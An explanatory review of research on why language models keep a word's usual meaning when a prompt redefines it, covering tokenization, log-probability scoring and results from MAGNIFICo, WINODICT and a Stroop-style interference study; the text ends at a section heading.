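# Why language models keep a word's usual meaning when a prompt redefines it

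## What happens when a prompt gives a familiar word a new meaning

A language model is a program that calculates which words are likely to come next in a text. The text a person gives it, called the prompt, can assign a familiar word a new meaning. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, tested models on such prompts. One begins with "A glossary for this document defines 'doctor' as 'forest'", followed by a request for a word related to "doctor" based on the glossary alone. A person who accepts the glossary will answer "forest", or perhaps "tree". A model may also answer "forest", or it may answer "hospital", as if the glossary were not there. Even when it answers "forest", it may give "hospital" a higher probability than the glossary justifies.

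A redefinition is a statement in a prompt that assigns a word or symbol a new meaning within that prompt. The usual meaning is the one a model learned from its training text. In Wang's comparison, "forest" is the target, the answer that fits the new meaning, and "hospital" is the distractor, the answer that fits the usual one.

The example is artificial, but people often redefine words. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) gives some cases: contracts define their capitalised terms, technical manuals narrow words like "pool", and in many online games a "tank" is a player who takes hits to protect the group. Programmers do it too. *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (2023) uses a line of Python that swaps the names of two built-in functions, "len" and "print".

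### From text to probabilities

Before a language model processes text, separate software cuts it into tokens, which are common strings of characters, and replaces each token with a number from a fixed list. A frequent word such as "doctor" usually becomes one token, and a rare word several. The same word can correspond to different tokens depending on capitals and spaces. To calculate a word's probability in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) therefore had to add up the probabilities of four written forms: lowercase and capitalised, each with and without a space in front. The software doesn't take meaning into account, so "doctor" gets the same number in a text where it stands for a forest as it does in a hospital brochure.

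The model is a long calculation with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. In pretraining, developers run the model over a huge collection of text, much of it from the internet, and have it predict each next token. Gradient descent, an automatic procedure, then shifts the weights slightly so that the token that actually came next would have received a higher probability. In that text, "doctor" often appears near "hospital", "patient" and "nurse", and much less often near "forest". To predict the text well, the weights have to reflect this pattern. The usual meaning of a word, so far as a model has one, consists of learned associations like these rather than definitions that someone entered.

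A trained model turns a prompt into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax formula converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1 by raising the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. For example, given "Thanks for all the", a model assigns some probability to "fish" and some to every other possible next word (Wollowski, 2024, *Transformers*). To write a longer answer, the program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

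The model's weights stay fixed while it processes a prompt. Only the input differs from one prompt to the next, but that can change the output a great deal. Most current language models are transformers, which process tokens in a series of layers. In each layer, the calculation for one token can use results from the tokens before it. When "doctor" appears for the second time in Wang's prompt, the values that represent it start from what the model learned about "doctor" in pretraining, and they can also pick up information from "forest" in the glossary line. No separate step deletes the old meaning.

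Researchers use the term in-context learning for picking up a task or a meaning from the prompt in this way, with no change to the model's weights. Patel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2023) argue in *MAGNIFICo* that this ability matters in practice because a model's training data stop at some date, and retraining it for every new usage costs too much. Some tests of in-context learning use invented words. *WINODICT* (Eisenschlos, Cole and colleagues, 2023), for instance, replaces the key word with a made-up one in puzzles that require working out what an expression refers to. A made-up word appears rarely or never in the training text, whereas a new definition of "doctor" has to compete with the word's many earlier uses there.

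### Stated definitions and examples of use

A prompt can give a word a new meaning by stating that meaning or by showing the word in use. Patel and colleagues tested both. They gave a word in an English question a special sense, such as "heavy" for a course worth four credits, and asked models to translate the question into SQL, a database query language. One version of the prompt described the new sense in one line. Another had no description, only five sample questions with their correct queries. They also wrote conversations of at least 2,000 tokens in which the speakers introduce and explain the word near the beginning. These prompts still state the definition, but the model has to find it among a lot of other talk.

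A stated definition settles a word's meaning, provided the model applies it, but examples can leave the meaning ambiguous because the model has to infer it. If every sample query for "heavy" selects courses with four credits, and no course in the database has more, "heavy" could mean "exactly four credits" or "at least four". Defining a word by pointing has a similar weakness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) describes a speaker who names a dog by saying "let this dog be called 'Freddie'", which works only because the situation makes one dog stand out among several. Examples do, however, show what a correct answer looks like, which a definition does not.

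A prompt can give examples of a word's new meaning without labeling them. Goworek and Dubossarsky wrote sentences such as "The letter eats crumbs", which uses "letter" where a reader expects "mouse", without explanation. They could then combine such a sentence with an explicit rule about the two words that either agreed or disagreed with the usage.

### Odds, log-probabilities and nats

Most measurements in this field compare the probabilities of two words. Suppose that after the glossary prompt a model gives "forest" a probability of 0.60 and "hospital" a probability of 0.03 (both figures are invented). The odds in favour of "forest" are 0.60 / 0.03, or 20 to 1. Researchers usually take the natural logarithm of each probability and subtract these log-probabilities. Here the difference is −0.51 − (−3.51) = 3.0, which is the logarithm of 20.

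This difference is measured in nats. A change of one nat multiplies or divides the odds by e, or about 2.7. If "forest" loses one nat of its lead, its odds drop from 20:1 to about 7.4:1. If it loses all three, the two words are equally likely.

Logarithms make it easy to score a word that takes up several tokens, because the tokens' probabilities multiply and their logarithms add. Wang scores longer answers this way, whereas Goworek and Dubossarsky count only the first token. For two single-token words, the difference in log-probability equals the difference in logits, because the softmax divides both by the same sum and the sum cancels. The lead of "forest" over "hospital" therefore does not depend on how the model scores any other word. However, the lead does not show how likely either word is. Probabilities of 0.006 and 0.0003 also give a lead of three nats, although the model would almost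 never write either word.

### Four possible outcomes

After a redefinition, a model's answer can turn out in one of these ways:

- The model follows the new meaning. It answers "forest", and the old link between doctors and hospitals has no effect on the probabilities.
- The model follows the usual meaning and answers "hospital". McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, include a prompt that redefines π as 462 and asks for its first digit; the right answer is 4, and a model that goes by the usual meaning gives 3. Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Scale*, report the same kind of lapse with physical constants and units of measure.
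- The answer is right, but the usual meaning still weighs on it. "Forest" comes out ahead of "hospital" by less than it would if the redefined word had nothing to do with hospitals. Interference is the name for this loss.
- The answer fits neither meaning.

Current models from the leading laboratories mostly answer correctly when the prompt states the new definition. Wu and Xiao tested models on the 1,244 questions of the test that contains the π example and published the results in November 2026. GPT-6-astra followed the stated meaning on 99.8% of the questions and GPT-5.6-terra on 95.0%, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so on only 63.0%. When Wu and Xiao deleted the redefinitions, the two GPT models used the usual meaning on about 98% of the questions, so their high scores come from the definitions and not from a quirk of the answer options.

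These percentages count right answers, and a model can answer correctly even when a word's usual meaning interferes. In a choice between two words, the answer is right whenever the target is more probable than the distractor, by any margin. Suppose two models both give "forest" a lead of five nats over "hospital" when the glossary redefines a neutral word such as "class". When it redefines "doctor" instead, the lead stays at five nats in one model and falls to three in the other. Both models still answer "forest", but in the second the odds have fallen from about 148:1 to 20:1. If the program always takes the most probable token, this drop doesn't change the output. If it samples tokens according to their probabilities, as is common, "hospital" will appear about seven times as often relative to "forest". A smaller lead is also easier for something else in the prompt to overturn.

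Telling the two models apart requires both their probabilities and a comparison prompt. Wang creates the comparison prompt by replacing "doctor" with a bland word, such as "class", in both the definition and the question, while keeping "forest" and "hospital". In a small Gemma model from 2024, "forest" was still much more probable than "hospital" when the prompt used "doctor", but its log-probability lead was almost nine nats smaller than with "class".

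Some scoring methods hide answers that fit neither meaning. McKenzie and colleagues offered the model two answers and rescaled their probabilities to add up to 1. This is a sensible way to score a multiple-choice test, but it counts every response as either the new meaning or the usual one. Goworek and Dubossarsky did not rescale the probabilities. They gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a mid-sized model from 2024, sentences to complete, such as "The cat chased the tiny gray", and averaged the results over 870 ordered pairs of words. A redefinition raised the average probability of the word it called for from 0% to 59% and cut that of the ordinary word from 18% to 2%. That leaves 39% for all other words. Not all of this is failure, because such sentences have many acceptable endings, and the ordinary word had only 18% before the redefinition. Some of it may still be confusion, but these two probabilities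 alone do not show how much.

### Stipulation and factual claims

A glossary that defines "doctor" as "forest" gives what philosophers call a stipulative definition, which assigns a meaning to a word and, in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "involves no commitment that the assigned meaning agrees with prior uses". A descriptive definition, by contrast, is wrong if it does not fit the way people already use the word. Because the glossary does not claim that doctors are forests, a reader may find its definition pointless or confusing but cannot call it false. The definition applies only within the passage, document or game its author had in mind, and "doctor" keeps its usual meaning everywhere else.

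A sentence such as "The Eiffel Tower stands in Rome" differs from a redefinition because it makes a claim about the world, which may be a mistake or a lie. The training text contains a great deal of evidence that the tower is in Paris, and a model behaves sensibly when it gives this evidence more weight than one stray sentence. Researchers usually discuss such cases as knowledge conflicts, in which the input contradicts what the model has learned, and ask which of the two the model follows.

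It is debatable how much the difference between a redefinition and a factual claim matters. McKenzie and colleagues treat redefinition as one case of a broader conflict between the information in a model's weights and the information in its prompt. They worry that a model unable to work with a new value for π may also ignore up-to-date facts from a search engine. Wang insists on the distinction, arguing that a system weighing uncertain evidence against its prior (here, what it would answer if the prompt contained no redefinition) has good reason to let a strong prior survive. If the system treats a stipulated definition the same way, some of the usual meaning will remain in the answer when none should. Wang does not show that language models work like this, but the argument explains why holding on to a prior, which is useful when a claim is doubtful, would be an error when the prompt supplies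 a definition.

The wording of a prompt can leave it unclear whether it gives a word a new meaning or states a claim. "Redefine π as 462" is plainly a stipulation, but "π is 462" could be either a stipulation or a false statement about geometry. If it is a false statement, a model that answers 3 is arguably correcting the user. Researchers testing redefinition have to rule out that reading before they can count the answer as a failure.

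Real documents often adjust a word's meaning without replacing it. Wu and Xiao describe a distribution agreement in which "Trademarks" covers only the names listed in an exhibit, and the distributor must report any unauthorised use of the Trademarks. The word's usual meaning is a good guide to most of that clause and misleads only when somebody asks about a similar name that is not on the list. The new meanings of "doctor" and "forest" have no such overlap with the usual ones, so nothing a model has learned about doctors helps it reach the right answer.

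## How the choice of word matters: fitting, meaningless and contrary words

Models can presumably follow a contract that narrows "Trademarks" more easily than a glossary that redefines "doctor" as "forest". It is less obvious how they would handle a made-up word, which has no usual meaning to either conflict with the new definition or support it. Two research groups compared different words under the same definitions, using models released between 2020 and 2023. Current models are far stronger, so the scores are out of date, but the comparisons are still the most direct evidence on the question.

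### Redefined words in database questions

The larger of the two tests is MAGNIFICo, the collection of database questions by Patel and colleagues. They started from Spider, an existing set of English questions paired with correct SQL queries, and defined 24 new meanings that could occur in such questions. Then they rewrote the questions so that a model needs the new meaning to produce the right query. They found some questions by searching for words like "lowest" and used a rule to swap in the new word. For others, they had GPT-4 paraphrase the question or used a small grammar to generate it from a template. At least one researcher checked each example by hand, and the finished test has 1,523 distinct questions.

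One question reads "Display information on those overpaid employees who joined after 1st April, 1995", where "overpaid" means earning more than 30,000. The correct query selects employees who earn more than 30,000 and were hired after that date. A program runs the model's query on the database and compares its output with the correct query's, so any query that returns the right rows counts as correct. Patel and colleagues also added rows to the tables to make a wrong query less likely to return the right output by chance.

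Six of the 24 meanings go by a phrase, such as "tracks within system length constraints" for names shorter than eight characters. The other 18 go by a single word, and for these the researchers wrote each question with three kinds of form:

- A plausible form is a real word that someone might well choose for the new meaning, such as "prevalent" for the most frequent value in a column.
- A foreign form is a scrambled string of English letters with no meaning. The name is misleading, because these strings are not words of another language. In their published code, *Evaluating the In-Context Learning Ability of Large Language Models* (2023), Patel and colleagues use the better label "nonsense".
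- An adversarial form is a real word whose usual meaning is contrary to the new one, as if "highest" stood for the lowest value (an invented example). "Adversarial" often refers to misspellings or other deliberate corruption of a text, but here the words are ordinary and correctly spelled.

A model that simply replaced the word with its definition would do equally well with fitting, meaningless and contrary words. Any difference in performance therefore shows that the word itself affects the answer.

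A model can also fail because it writes bad SQL. To allow for this, each question has a base version that states the meaning outright, for example by asking for employees with a salary above 30,000. Patel and colleagues divide a model's accuracy on the redefined questions by its accuracy on the base versions:

Relative performance = min(accuracy with the new meaning / accuracy on base questions, 1) × 100

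Suppose a model answers 60% of the base questions correctly and 48% of the same questions when they use a redefined word. Its relative performance is 0.48 / 0.60 × 100, or 80. A much weaker model that goes from 15% to 12% also gets 80. If the first model instead answered 63% correctly with the redefined word, the formula would cap its score at 100.

The ratio removes most of the effect of SQL skill, but it makes the scores of weak models very noisy. If a model answers only five of 50 base questions correctly, one more or one fewer correct answer changes its relative performance by 20 points. Patel and colleagues excluded any meaning for which a model's base accuracy was below 5%, and they acknowledge that the small models' results still vary more.

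### Fitting words did best

Patel and colleagues ran 11 models in their main experiments, including GPT-3.5-Turbo in its March 2023 version, StarCoder (a model trained on program code) and LLaMA in sizes from 7 to 30 billion weights. They dropped another of the 11, RWKV-14B, from most comparisons because it wrote such poor SQL. The relative performance of the others tended to be best with plausible words, lower with scrambled strings and lowest with words whose usual meaning was contrary to the new one. The researchers attribute this to "strong semantic priors". They also plotted scores for GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 but didn't discuss them.

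Scrambled strings were, surprisingly, harder for models than plausible words. If a word's usual meaning could only interfere, a string without one should be the easiest case. The usual meaning must therefore also be able to help, depending on whether it agrees with the new definition. "Prevalent" already leads a model towards the most frequent value, so the definition only reinforces it.

The scores for plausible words are hard to interpret, because a model can answer some of the questions correctly without using the definition. "Runner-up" for the second-largest value and "accumulated" for a sum are close to the ordinary senses of those words. By contrast, nobody could guess that "heavy" means a course worth exactly four credits, or that "requirement-id" means the product of two identification numbers. "Alias", which stands for a student's last and first names joined together, arguably suggests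 the wrong meaning. Patel and colleagues ran the questions with no definition or examples, which shows how well a model does by guessing alone, but they left those runs out of their comparison of the three forms.

The comparison also averages over prompts that describe the new meaning and prompts that only show it in five sample queries. A fitting word can help more in the second case, because the sample queries leave the exact meaning open and "overpaid" narrows the possibilities, which a scrambled string can't do. A full description makes that hint redundant, so a model that still benefits from it is using something besides the definition. The same behaviour causes problems when the word is contrary.

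### Definitions in the middle of a conversation

The advantage of plausible words disappeared when the definition came up in a long conversation. Patel and colleagues had GPT-4 write dialogues between two users of a database. In one, a speaker remarks early on that some people are overpaid. The other asks what that means, and the first casually explains that anyone earning more than 30,000 is overpaid. The conversation then turns to other things and never mentions the word again. The tested model received the whole dialogue before the table structure and the question.

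Only GPT-3.5-Turbo and StarCoder could process prompts of this length. The researchers tested them on 583 questions covering eight of the new meanings, with the following relative performance:

| Model and form | Definition stated directly | Definition in a long dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, plausible word | 91.46 | 84.87 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, scrambled string | 85.95 | 87.63 |
| StarCoder, plausible word | 79.40 | 68.91 |
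| StarCoder, scrambled string | 80.74 | 80.55 |

With plausible words, the dialogue lowered GPT-3.5-Turbo's score by 6.6 points and StarCoder's by 10.5. With scrambled strings, GPT-3.5-Turbo gained 1.7 points and StarCoder lost 0.2. Changes this small could easily be chance in a set of 583 questions, so it is safest to assume the dialogue had no effect with scrambled strings. StarCoder's loss with plausible words is much less likely to be chance, and prompt length cannot explain it, because the prompts with scrambled strings were about as long.

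Even when given a direct definition, StarCoder did no better with plausible words than with scrambled strings on these eight meanings, so the overall trend across models does not hold for every model and set of words.

Patel and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the models may pay less attention to the explanation when the word is familiar, because that part of the conversation looks more normal. Another possibility is that the dialogue doesn't make clear that the remark is a definition. "Anyone who earns more than 30,000 is overpaid" sounds like one person's opinion about pay, and a model could reasonably ignore it when later asked about overpaid employees. If the speaker had used a scrambled string instead, the sentence could hardly be anything except a definition. The models' error would then be a failure to recognise a definition, which could happen even if the word's usual meaning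 did not strongly influence them. A dialogue in which the speakers explicitly agree to use "overpaid" in the new sense would help to tell the two explanations apart.

### Examples, placement and combined definitions

The scores also depended on how the prompt explained the new meaning. All the models did well when the prompt contained examples of the new meaning in use. Their scores differed more with a one-line description, where GPT-3.5-Turbo and the 30-billion-weight LLaMA did best and the smallest LLaMA struggled. Instruction tuning, further training that teaches a pretrained model to follow instructions, also helped with descriptions, often by a wide margin. Patel and colleagues find this puzzling because instruction tuning does not teach a model new word meanings. It may simply make models treat a line such as "The word 'overpay' refers to those with salary more than 30000" as something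 to act on. Instruction tuning would then change how much weight the definition gets but not the associations of "overpaid".

GPT-3.5-Turbo and StarCoder both did better when the definition came near the end of the prompt than near the beginning, whether it stood alone or was part of a dialogue. StarCoder's scores varied much more.

Questions with two redefined words were much harder. Patel and colleagues combined pairs of existing questions about the same database, so that the right query required both new meanings. GPT-3.5-Turbo did best, StarCoder came a distant second, and the other models solved hardly any. Besides handling the conflict between meanings, the model has to fit two pieces of SQL together, which small models are bad at. When the redefined words were scrambled strings, though, models also had more trouble if they had to learn each meaning from its own set of sample queries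 than if the prompt described both.

LLaMA, StarCoder and GPT-3.5-Turbo learned redefined phrases well from a description alone, and StarCoder outperformed GPT-3.5-Turbo. Two versions of MPT-7B did badly, although they had done comparatively well with single words. Patel and colleagues conclude that learning a new meaning for a phrase is a separate task from learning one for a word, but six phrases and 279 questions are weak evidence for that. They also did not test scrambled or contrary forms of the phrases, so these results cannot show whether a phrase's usual meaning interferes with learning a new one.

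### Invented and reassigned words in pronoun puzzles

Unlike MAGNIFICo, Eisenschlos and colleagues' WINODICT includes words whose usual meaning is merely unrelated to the new one, as "doctor" is to "forest". It builds on two older collections of puzzles, Winograd and WinoGrande, in which the reader has to decide what a pronoun or a blank refers to. One puzzle reads, "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." "They" refers to the councilmen, but would refer to the demonstrators if "feared" were replaced with "advocated". Because the answer depends on one word, a puzzle like this can test whether a model has understood that word.

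Eisenschlos and colleagues replaced the key word with an invented one and supplied a dictionary definition. For instance, they changed "feared" to "plested" and explained that to plest means to be scared of something or to want to avoid it. They generated the invented words from letter sequences that are common in English and gave them suitable endings, so they look much more natural than MAGNIFICo's scrambled strings. The test has 496 puzzles, 180 from Winograd and 316 from WinoGrande.

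The researchers get a model's answer by inserting each candidate in turn and comparing the log-probabilities of the text that follows. In their main version, that text includes the definition, which comes after the puzzle. If the model gives "plested violence" and its definition a higher total log-probability after "the city councilmen" than after "the demonstrators", its answer is the councilmen. This is an odd way to use a definition, since the model processes the word before its explanation. The researchers also tried putting the definition first, as in a glossary, and replacing it with synonyms.

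In another condition, called "meaning shift", the key word is an existing English word with a new definition. The table shows the percentage of right answers for PaLM-540B, the largest model in the study, with five solved puzzles in the prompt. Each cell lists the Winograd score first and the WinoGrande score second. Guessing would score 50%.

| Key word | Definition before the puzzle | Definition after | Synonyms after | No definition |
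|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original word | 85.5 / 74.0 | 93.8 / 84.4 | 91.6 / 83.2 | 95.6 / 85.8 |
| Invented word | 72.2 / 62.7 | 78.6 / 68.5 | 88.4 / 78.2 | 52.0 / 51.9 |
| Existing word, new definition | 66.1 / 60.8 | 75.6 / 60.4 | 83.3 / 74.7 | 51.1 / 49.7 |

Without a definition, the model could only guess at puzzles with invented or reassigned words. Its higher scores in the other columns therefore come from the definitions and not from other clues in the sentences.

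Existing words with new definitions were the hardest. In every column that supplies a definition or synonyms, their scores are 1.9 to 8.1 points lower than those for invented words. When the synonyms come before the puzzle, a condition not in the table, the gaps are 4.7 points on Winograd and 0.4 on WinoGrande. Any single gap is weak evidence, because one percentage point on Winograd is fewer than two questions. All eight gaps go the same way, but they are not independent, because every condition uses the same puzzles.

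Eisenschlos and colleagues take the result to mean that the familiar words distract the model. Without a definition, the model scored about 50%. It would have scored well below that if the usual meanings of the reassigned words had tended to favour the wrong candidate, so they favoured the right and the wrong candidate about equally often. The usual meanings still lowered accuracy, which suggests that an unrelated meaning can do harm even when it does not point to one particular wrong answer.

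The harm was small compared with that of not knowing the word at all. Replacing the original word with an invented one and a definition lowered accuracy by about 17 points on both sets of puzzles, and replacing the invented word with a reassigned one lowered it by another three to eight. Some of those 17 points may come from the format of the prompt. PaLM-540B's accuracy on the Winograd puzzles dropped from 95.6% to 85.5% when a correct but redundant definition of the original word came before the puzzle. A model that has trouble with a redefinition may therefore be having trouble with definitions in general.

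How the prompt supplied the meaning mattered more than whether the word was invented or reassigned. With a synonym given after the puzzle, accuracy for reassigned words reached 83.3% on Winograd, higher than for invented words with a definition. Eisenschlos and colleagues suggest that a synonym lets the model simply substitute one word for another, while a definition requires it to put a meaning together. Consistent with this, accuracy was lower on the quarter of the puzzles with the longest definitions, by about 12% in relative terms on Winograd and 5% on WinoGrande.

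This test can't show whether a word's usual meaning interferes with a new definition in the smaller models. The 8-billion-weight PaLM and the three smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to chance with invented words, so they could hardly use the definition even when the word had no usual meaning to interfere. Ten human volunteers, who did not have to be native speakers of English, correctly answered 91.7% of the Winograd puzzles and 83.3% of the WinoGrande puzzles with invented words. They did not take the version with reassigned words.

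### Meaning, tokens and conspicuousness

Replacing one word with another changes the usual meaning, but it can also change the number of tokens and how much the word stands out from the surrounding text. Either of these other changes might explain some of the results.

Tokenization is the more serious alternative explanation. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) points out that a made-up word usually reaches the model in several pieces. The model has to combine them into something like a single word before it can connect that word with a definition, and it has to match the same series of pieces when the word appears again in the question. This could explain why scrambled strings did worse than plausible words in MAGNIFICo, even if the meaning of the plausible words didn't help.

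The number of tokens does not explain the results for contrary words. These are ordinary English words, like the plausible ones, and should be about as easy to process. If only the number of tokens mattered, models would have scored higher with them than with the scrambled strings, but they scored lower. In WINODICT, scores were also lower for existing words than for invented ones, although existing words would normally take up fewer tokens. Eisenschlos and colleagues sorted their invented words by number of tokens and found no clear relation to accuracy in PaLM-540B.

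That last finding may not carry over to MAGNIFICo. Every three-letter sequence in a WINODICT word occurs in some real English word, so the word probably splits into fairly long, familiar tokens. Scrambled letters can split into many short tokens or even single characters. Patel and colleagues did not report scores by number of tokens, so the gap between their plausible words and scrambled strings could come from the missing meaning, the awkward spelling or both.

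The pieces of a made-up word can also have associations of their own. Researchers often use such words on the assumption that they have none, which is only roughly right. *DERELAB* (2026), a test of whether models revise conclusions when new information comes in, uses made-up words to keep models from answering from remembered knowledge instead of reasoning from the premises. *Pseudowords as probes* cites evidence that words with a token in common tend to be related in meaning, even when they share no meaningful part such as a stem or an ending. But the study itself finds that language models show little of people's sensitivity to word parts, which suggests that these associations are weak.

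Grammar is another source of unwanted clues. *Rapid Word Learning Through Meta In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a baseline that replaces any word with "dax" or "wug", whatever its part of speech. This could mislead Llama-3, which can pick up information about a word's form from its tokens. A bare "dax" in place of a past-tense verb is not only unfamiliar but also lacks the expected ending. WINODICT's "plested" has that ending, but MAGNIFICo's scrambled strings have no recognisable endings.

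Scrambled strings could have an advantage because they stand out. A reader who comes across one in ordinary English is likely to stop and look for an explanation, whereas "overpaid" gives no reason to stop. So far, only the dialogue experiment fits this idea. When the prompt gives a direct, one-line definition, there is little else to distract from it, so standing out should matter less, and in that case scrambled strings did worse on average than plausible words. Neither study measured whether the models gave scrambled strings more weight.

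Of these factors, only a word's usual meaning can therefore explain why contrary and reassigned words do worst. Scrambled strings fall in the middle, which could have more than one explanation. Separating the factors would require words matched for length in tokens, or a dialogue that puts a plausible word in capitals or quotation marks so that it also stands out. Neither study does this, and neither measures how strong a word's associations are, as Wang's comparison of "doctor" with "class" is designed to do.

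### Forms and models still to test

Neither MAGNIFICo nor WINODICT redefines real foreign words, misspelled words or rare words that have their own token. Testing these would help separate the effect of having few associations from the effect of being split into several tokens, since scrambled strings combine the two. A misspelling such as "docter" probably keeps many of the associations of "doctor" but reaches the model as different tokens. A rare single-token word would have few associations, but the model wouldn't need to put pieces together to read it. The model may know a foreign word's usual meaning well, although an English prompt gives it less reason to use that meaning.

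Eisenschlos and colleagues came closest to testing foreign words in a pilot with 20 handwritten puzzles. They took meanings for which English has no single word, such as that of the Spanish "estrenar" (to wear a piece of clothing for the first time), but attached them to invented words instead of the Spanish ones. They wanted to rule out the possibility that a model could take a shortcut by finding an existing English word that fits the definition and solving the original puzzle. With five solved examples in the prompt, PaLM-540B got 76% of the new puzzles right and GPT-3 Davinci 68%, close to their results on the main test. The shortcut therefore probably does not explain the main results, but 20 puzzles are too few to say much more.

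No one seems to have published a rerun of either test on models from 2025 or 2026. Wu and Xiao report high scores for redefined constants, so the best current models would probably get nearly all of these questions right, at least with one clear definition and one redefined word. Whether contrary words would still be harder for them than fitting ones is an open question, and right answers alone might not settle it. More recent redefinition tests mostly use real words, such as the ordinary nouns that Goworek and Dubossarsky swap for one another, so they do not compare real words with meaningless strings.

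The closest recent evidence comes from *KoAGE* (2026), which tested 13 commercial models on words that recently entered Korean. Most of the institutional terms are strings of nouns whose parts reveal the meaning. Half of the colloquial words are blends and abbreviations, which omit some of those parts. The colloquial words were the hardest for the models, with or without a definition. Seeing a word used in a sentence raised accuracy by 13 points for institutional terms and by 20 or 21 points for words from the other two domains, so context helped more when a word's form revealed less of its meaning. This fits the advantage that Patel and colleagues found for plausible words in 2023. But a new Korean blend has no established meaning to overcome, so *KoAGE* cannot show whether contrary words still mislead current models.

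## How strongly the usual meaning pulls, even under a correct answer

The tests with database questions and pronoun puzzles counted right answers, so they could not detect interference from the usual meaning when the model still answered correctly. Wang designed an experiment to measure this interference, based on a well-known psychology experiment.

In the Stroop task, a person sees colour names printed in ink of another colour, such as "red" in blue ink, and has to name the ink colour rather than read the word. Stroop (1935), in *Studies of Interference in Serial Verbal Reactions*, found that 100 students took an average of 110.3 seconds to name 100 of these ink colours, but 63.3 seconds to name the colours of 100 plain squares.

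The students had to correct their mistakes and left few uncorrected, so the habit of reading slowed them down but led to few wrong final answers. A language model has no such delay to measure, because it does essentially the same calculation for a token whether the word is easy or hard. Wang therefore compares probabilities. Wang takes only the design of the experiment from psychology, a design that doesn't depend on people and models processing words alike.

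### The same two answers with a different word

Each item in the experiment has a familiar word (such as "doctor"), a target ("forest") and a distractor ("hospital"). The conflict prompt redefines the familiar word, and the neutral prompt replaces it with a word that has weak associations, such as "class". The neutral word serves as a control, as coloured squares did in Stroop's experiment.

Both prompts use the same two answers, so most of the differences between those answers cancel out. If "forest" is more common than "hospital" or has fewer tokens, it has that advantage in both prompts. If the control prompt used a different pair, these differences would be mixed with the effect of the redefined word.

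The score for each prompt is the target's lead in log-probability:

S = log P(target) − log P(distractor)

Any single neutral word might have awkward associations of its own, so Wang uses several for each item and averages their scores:

Interference = average S with the neutral words − S with the familiar word

A positive value means that the target had a smaller lead when the prompt redefined the familiar word. For the doctor item, the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B, a small model from 2024, produced these scores with the glossary prompt:

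| Word defined as "forest" | S, in nats | Odds of "forest" over "hospital" |
|---|---|---|
| "doctor" | 8.03 | about 3,000 to 1 |
| "class" | 16.78 | about 19 million to 1 |
| Average of six neutral words | 16.64 | about 17 million to 1 |

The interference is 16.64 − 8.03, or 8.61 nats, which means that using "doctor" cut the odds in favour of "forest" by a factor of about 5,500. A program choosing between these two words according to their probabilities would still pick "hospital" only about once in 3,000 tries, so hardly any user would notice the difference.

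### Copying and association

A large lead for "forest" does not prove that the model has understood the definition, because a model could score well by repeating a word from the prompt without connecting it to "doctor". The target is always the defining word, which is already in the prompt. "Tree" would also be a sensible answer, but it doesn't count towards S. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025), a study of GPT-2 XL and four Llama models, found that models give significantly higher logits to tokens that appear in the prompt. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) expresses this effect in the same unit as S, as the rise in a token's log-probability when a text containing it comes before the question. The effect probably boosts "forest" but not "hospital".

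The comparison with neutral words removes this boost if it is equally large in both prompts. It may not be exactly equal, since *Llama See, Llama Do* also found that meaning influences the effect. But a general tendency to copy cannot by itself explain why "forest"'s lead shrinks when "doctor" replaces "class".

The lost lead could come from extra probability on "hospital" or from less probability on "forest", and interference is the same number in both cases. The word "doctor" makes "hospital" more likely in almost any text, so a model might apply the glossary correctly and still give "hospital" some extra probability. Or it might give "forest" less probability because it has connected the definition to the word less firmly.

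Zero interference may also be the wrong standard for a purely pretrained model. Pretraining teaches a model to predict what people write, and someone using this odd glossary is presumably more likely to write "hospital" by mistake after "doctor" than after "class". A perfect predictor of human text would then show a little interference. The measure is easier to interpret for instruction-tuned models, which are supposed to follow definitions and so should show none.

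### Four kinds of redefinition

Wang tested 176 items of four kinds on 11 models, counting the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of a model separately. The models have between 1 and 9 billion weights and date from 2023 and 2024. The table gives the average interference for each kind of item, the factor by which that much interference reduces the odds, and the share of measurements in which the interference was positive.

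| Kind of redefinition | Example | Items | Interference, in nats | Odds divided by | Share positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | "small" means "big" | 80 | 1.16 | 3.2 | 70% |
| Arbitrary | "apple" means "river" | 36 | 3.97 | 53 | 92% |
| Double meaning or name | "jaguar" means "car" | 30 | 2.66 | 14 | 86% |
| Technical term | "thread" means "process" | 30 | 2.54 | 13 | 84% |

The doctor item illustrates the method well but exaggerates the typical effect. It is an arbitrary redefinition, and its 8.61 nats are more than twice the average for that group. It also comes from the model with the highest average for arbitrary redefinitions, 6.33 nats.

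Many of the double meanings and technical terms are not really new. Jaguar is a make of car, and in computing a thread is part of a process, so the prompt mostly selects a sense or association the model has already learned. This is closer to what contracts and manuals do than defining "doctor" as "forest". The target still lost more than 2.5 nats on average, so another sense evidently affects the probabilities even when the model knows the right one.

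Antonyms had the smallest average effect. This seems at odds with the results of Patel and colleagues, in which models did worst with words whose usual meaning was contrary to the new one. But their test compared those words with scrambled strings and with words whose usual meaning fit the new one, not with real words of unrelated meaning. Their models also had to turn the new meaning into a database query, whereas here the right answer is a word from the prompt.

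In the antonym prompts, Wang also asks for "a synonym of" the redefined word, rather than "a word related to" it as in the other items. Opposites are closely related, so asking for a word related to "small" would invite the answer "big" even without a redefinition. Asking for a synonym keeps the two answers apart, but Wang raises the possibility, without testing it, that this wording may also make instruction-tuned models more likely to produce an opposite.

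Another, simpler reason may be that "small" is strongly associated with "big", so the familiar word in a conflict prompt probably supports the target as well as the distractor, while a neutral word supports neither. The added support for "big" would offset some of the interference and could even make it negative, as it was on average for antonyms in the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B (−0.63 nats). The small average for antonyms is therefore poor evidence that models easily reverse a word's meaning. Testing that would require giving the same word both a contrary and an unrelated new meaning, and asking about both in the same way.

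### Differences between prompts and models

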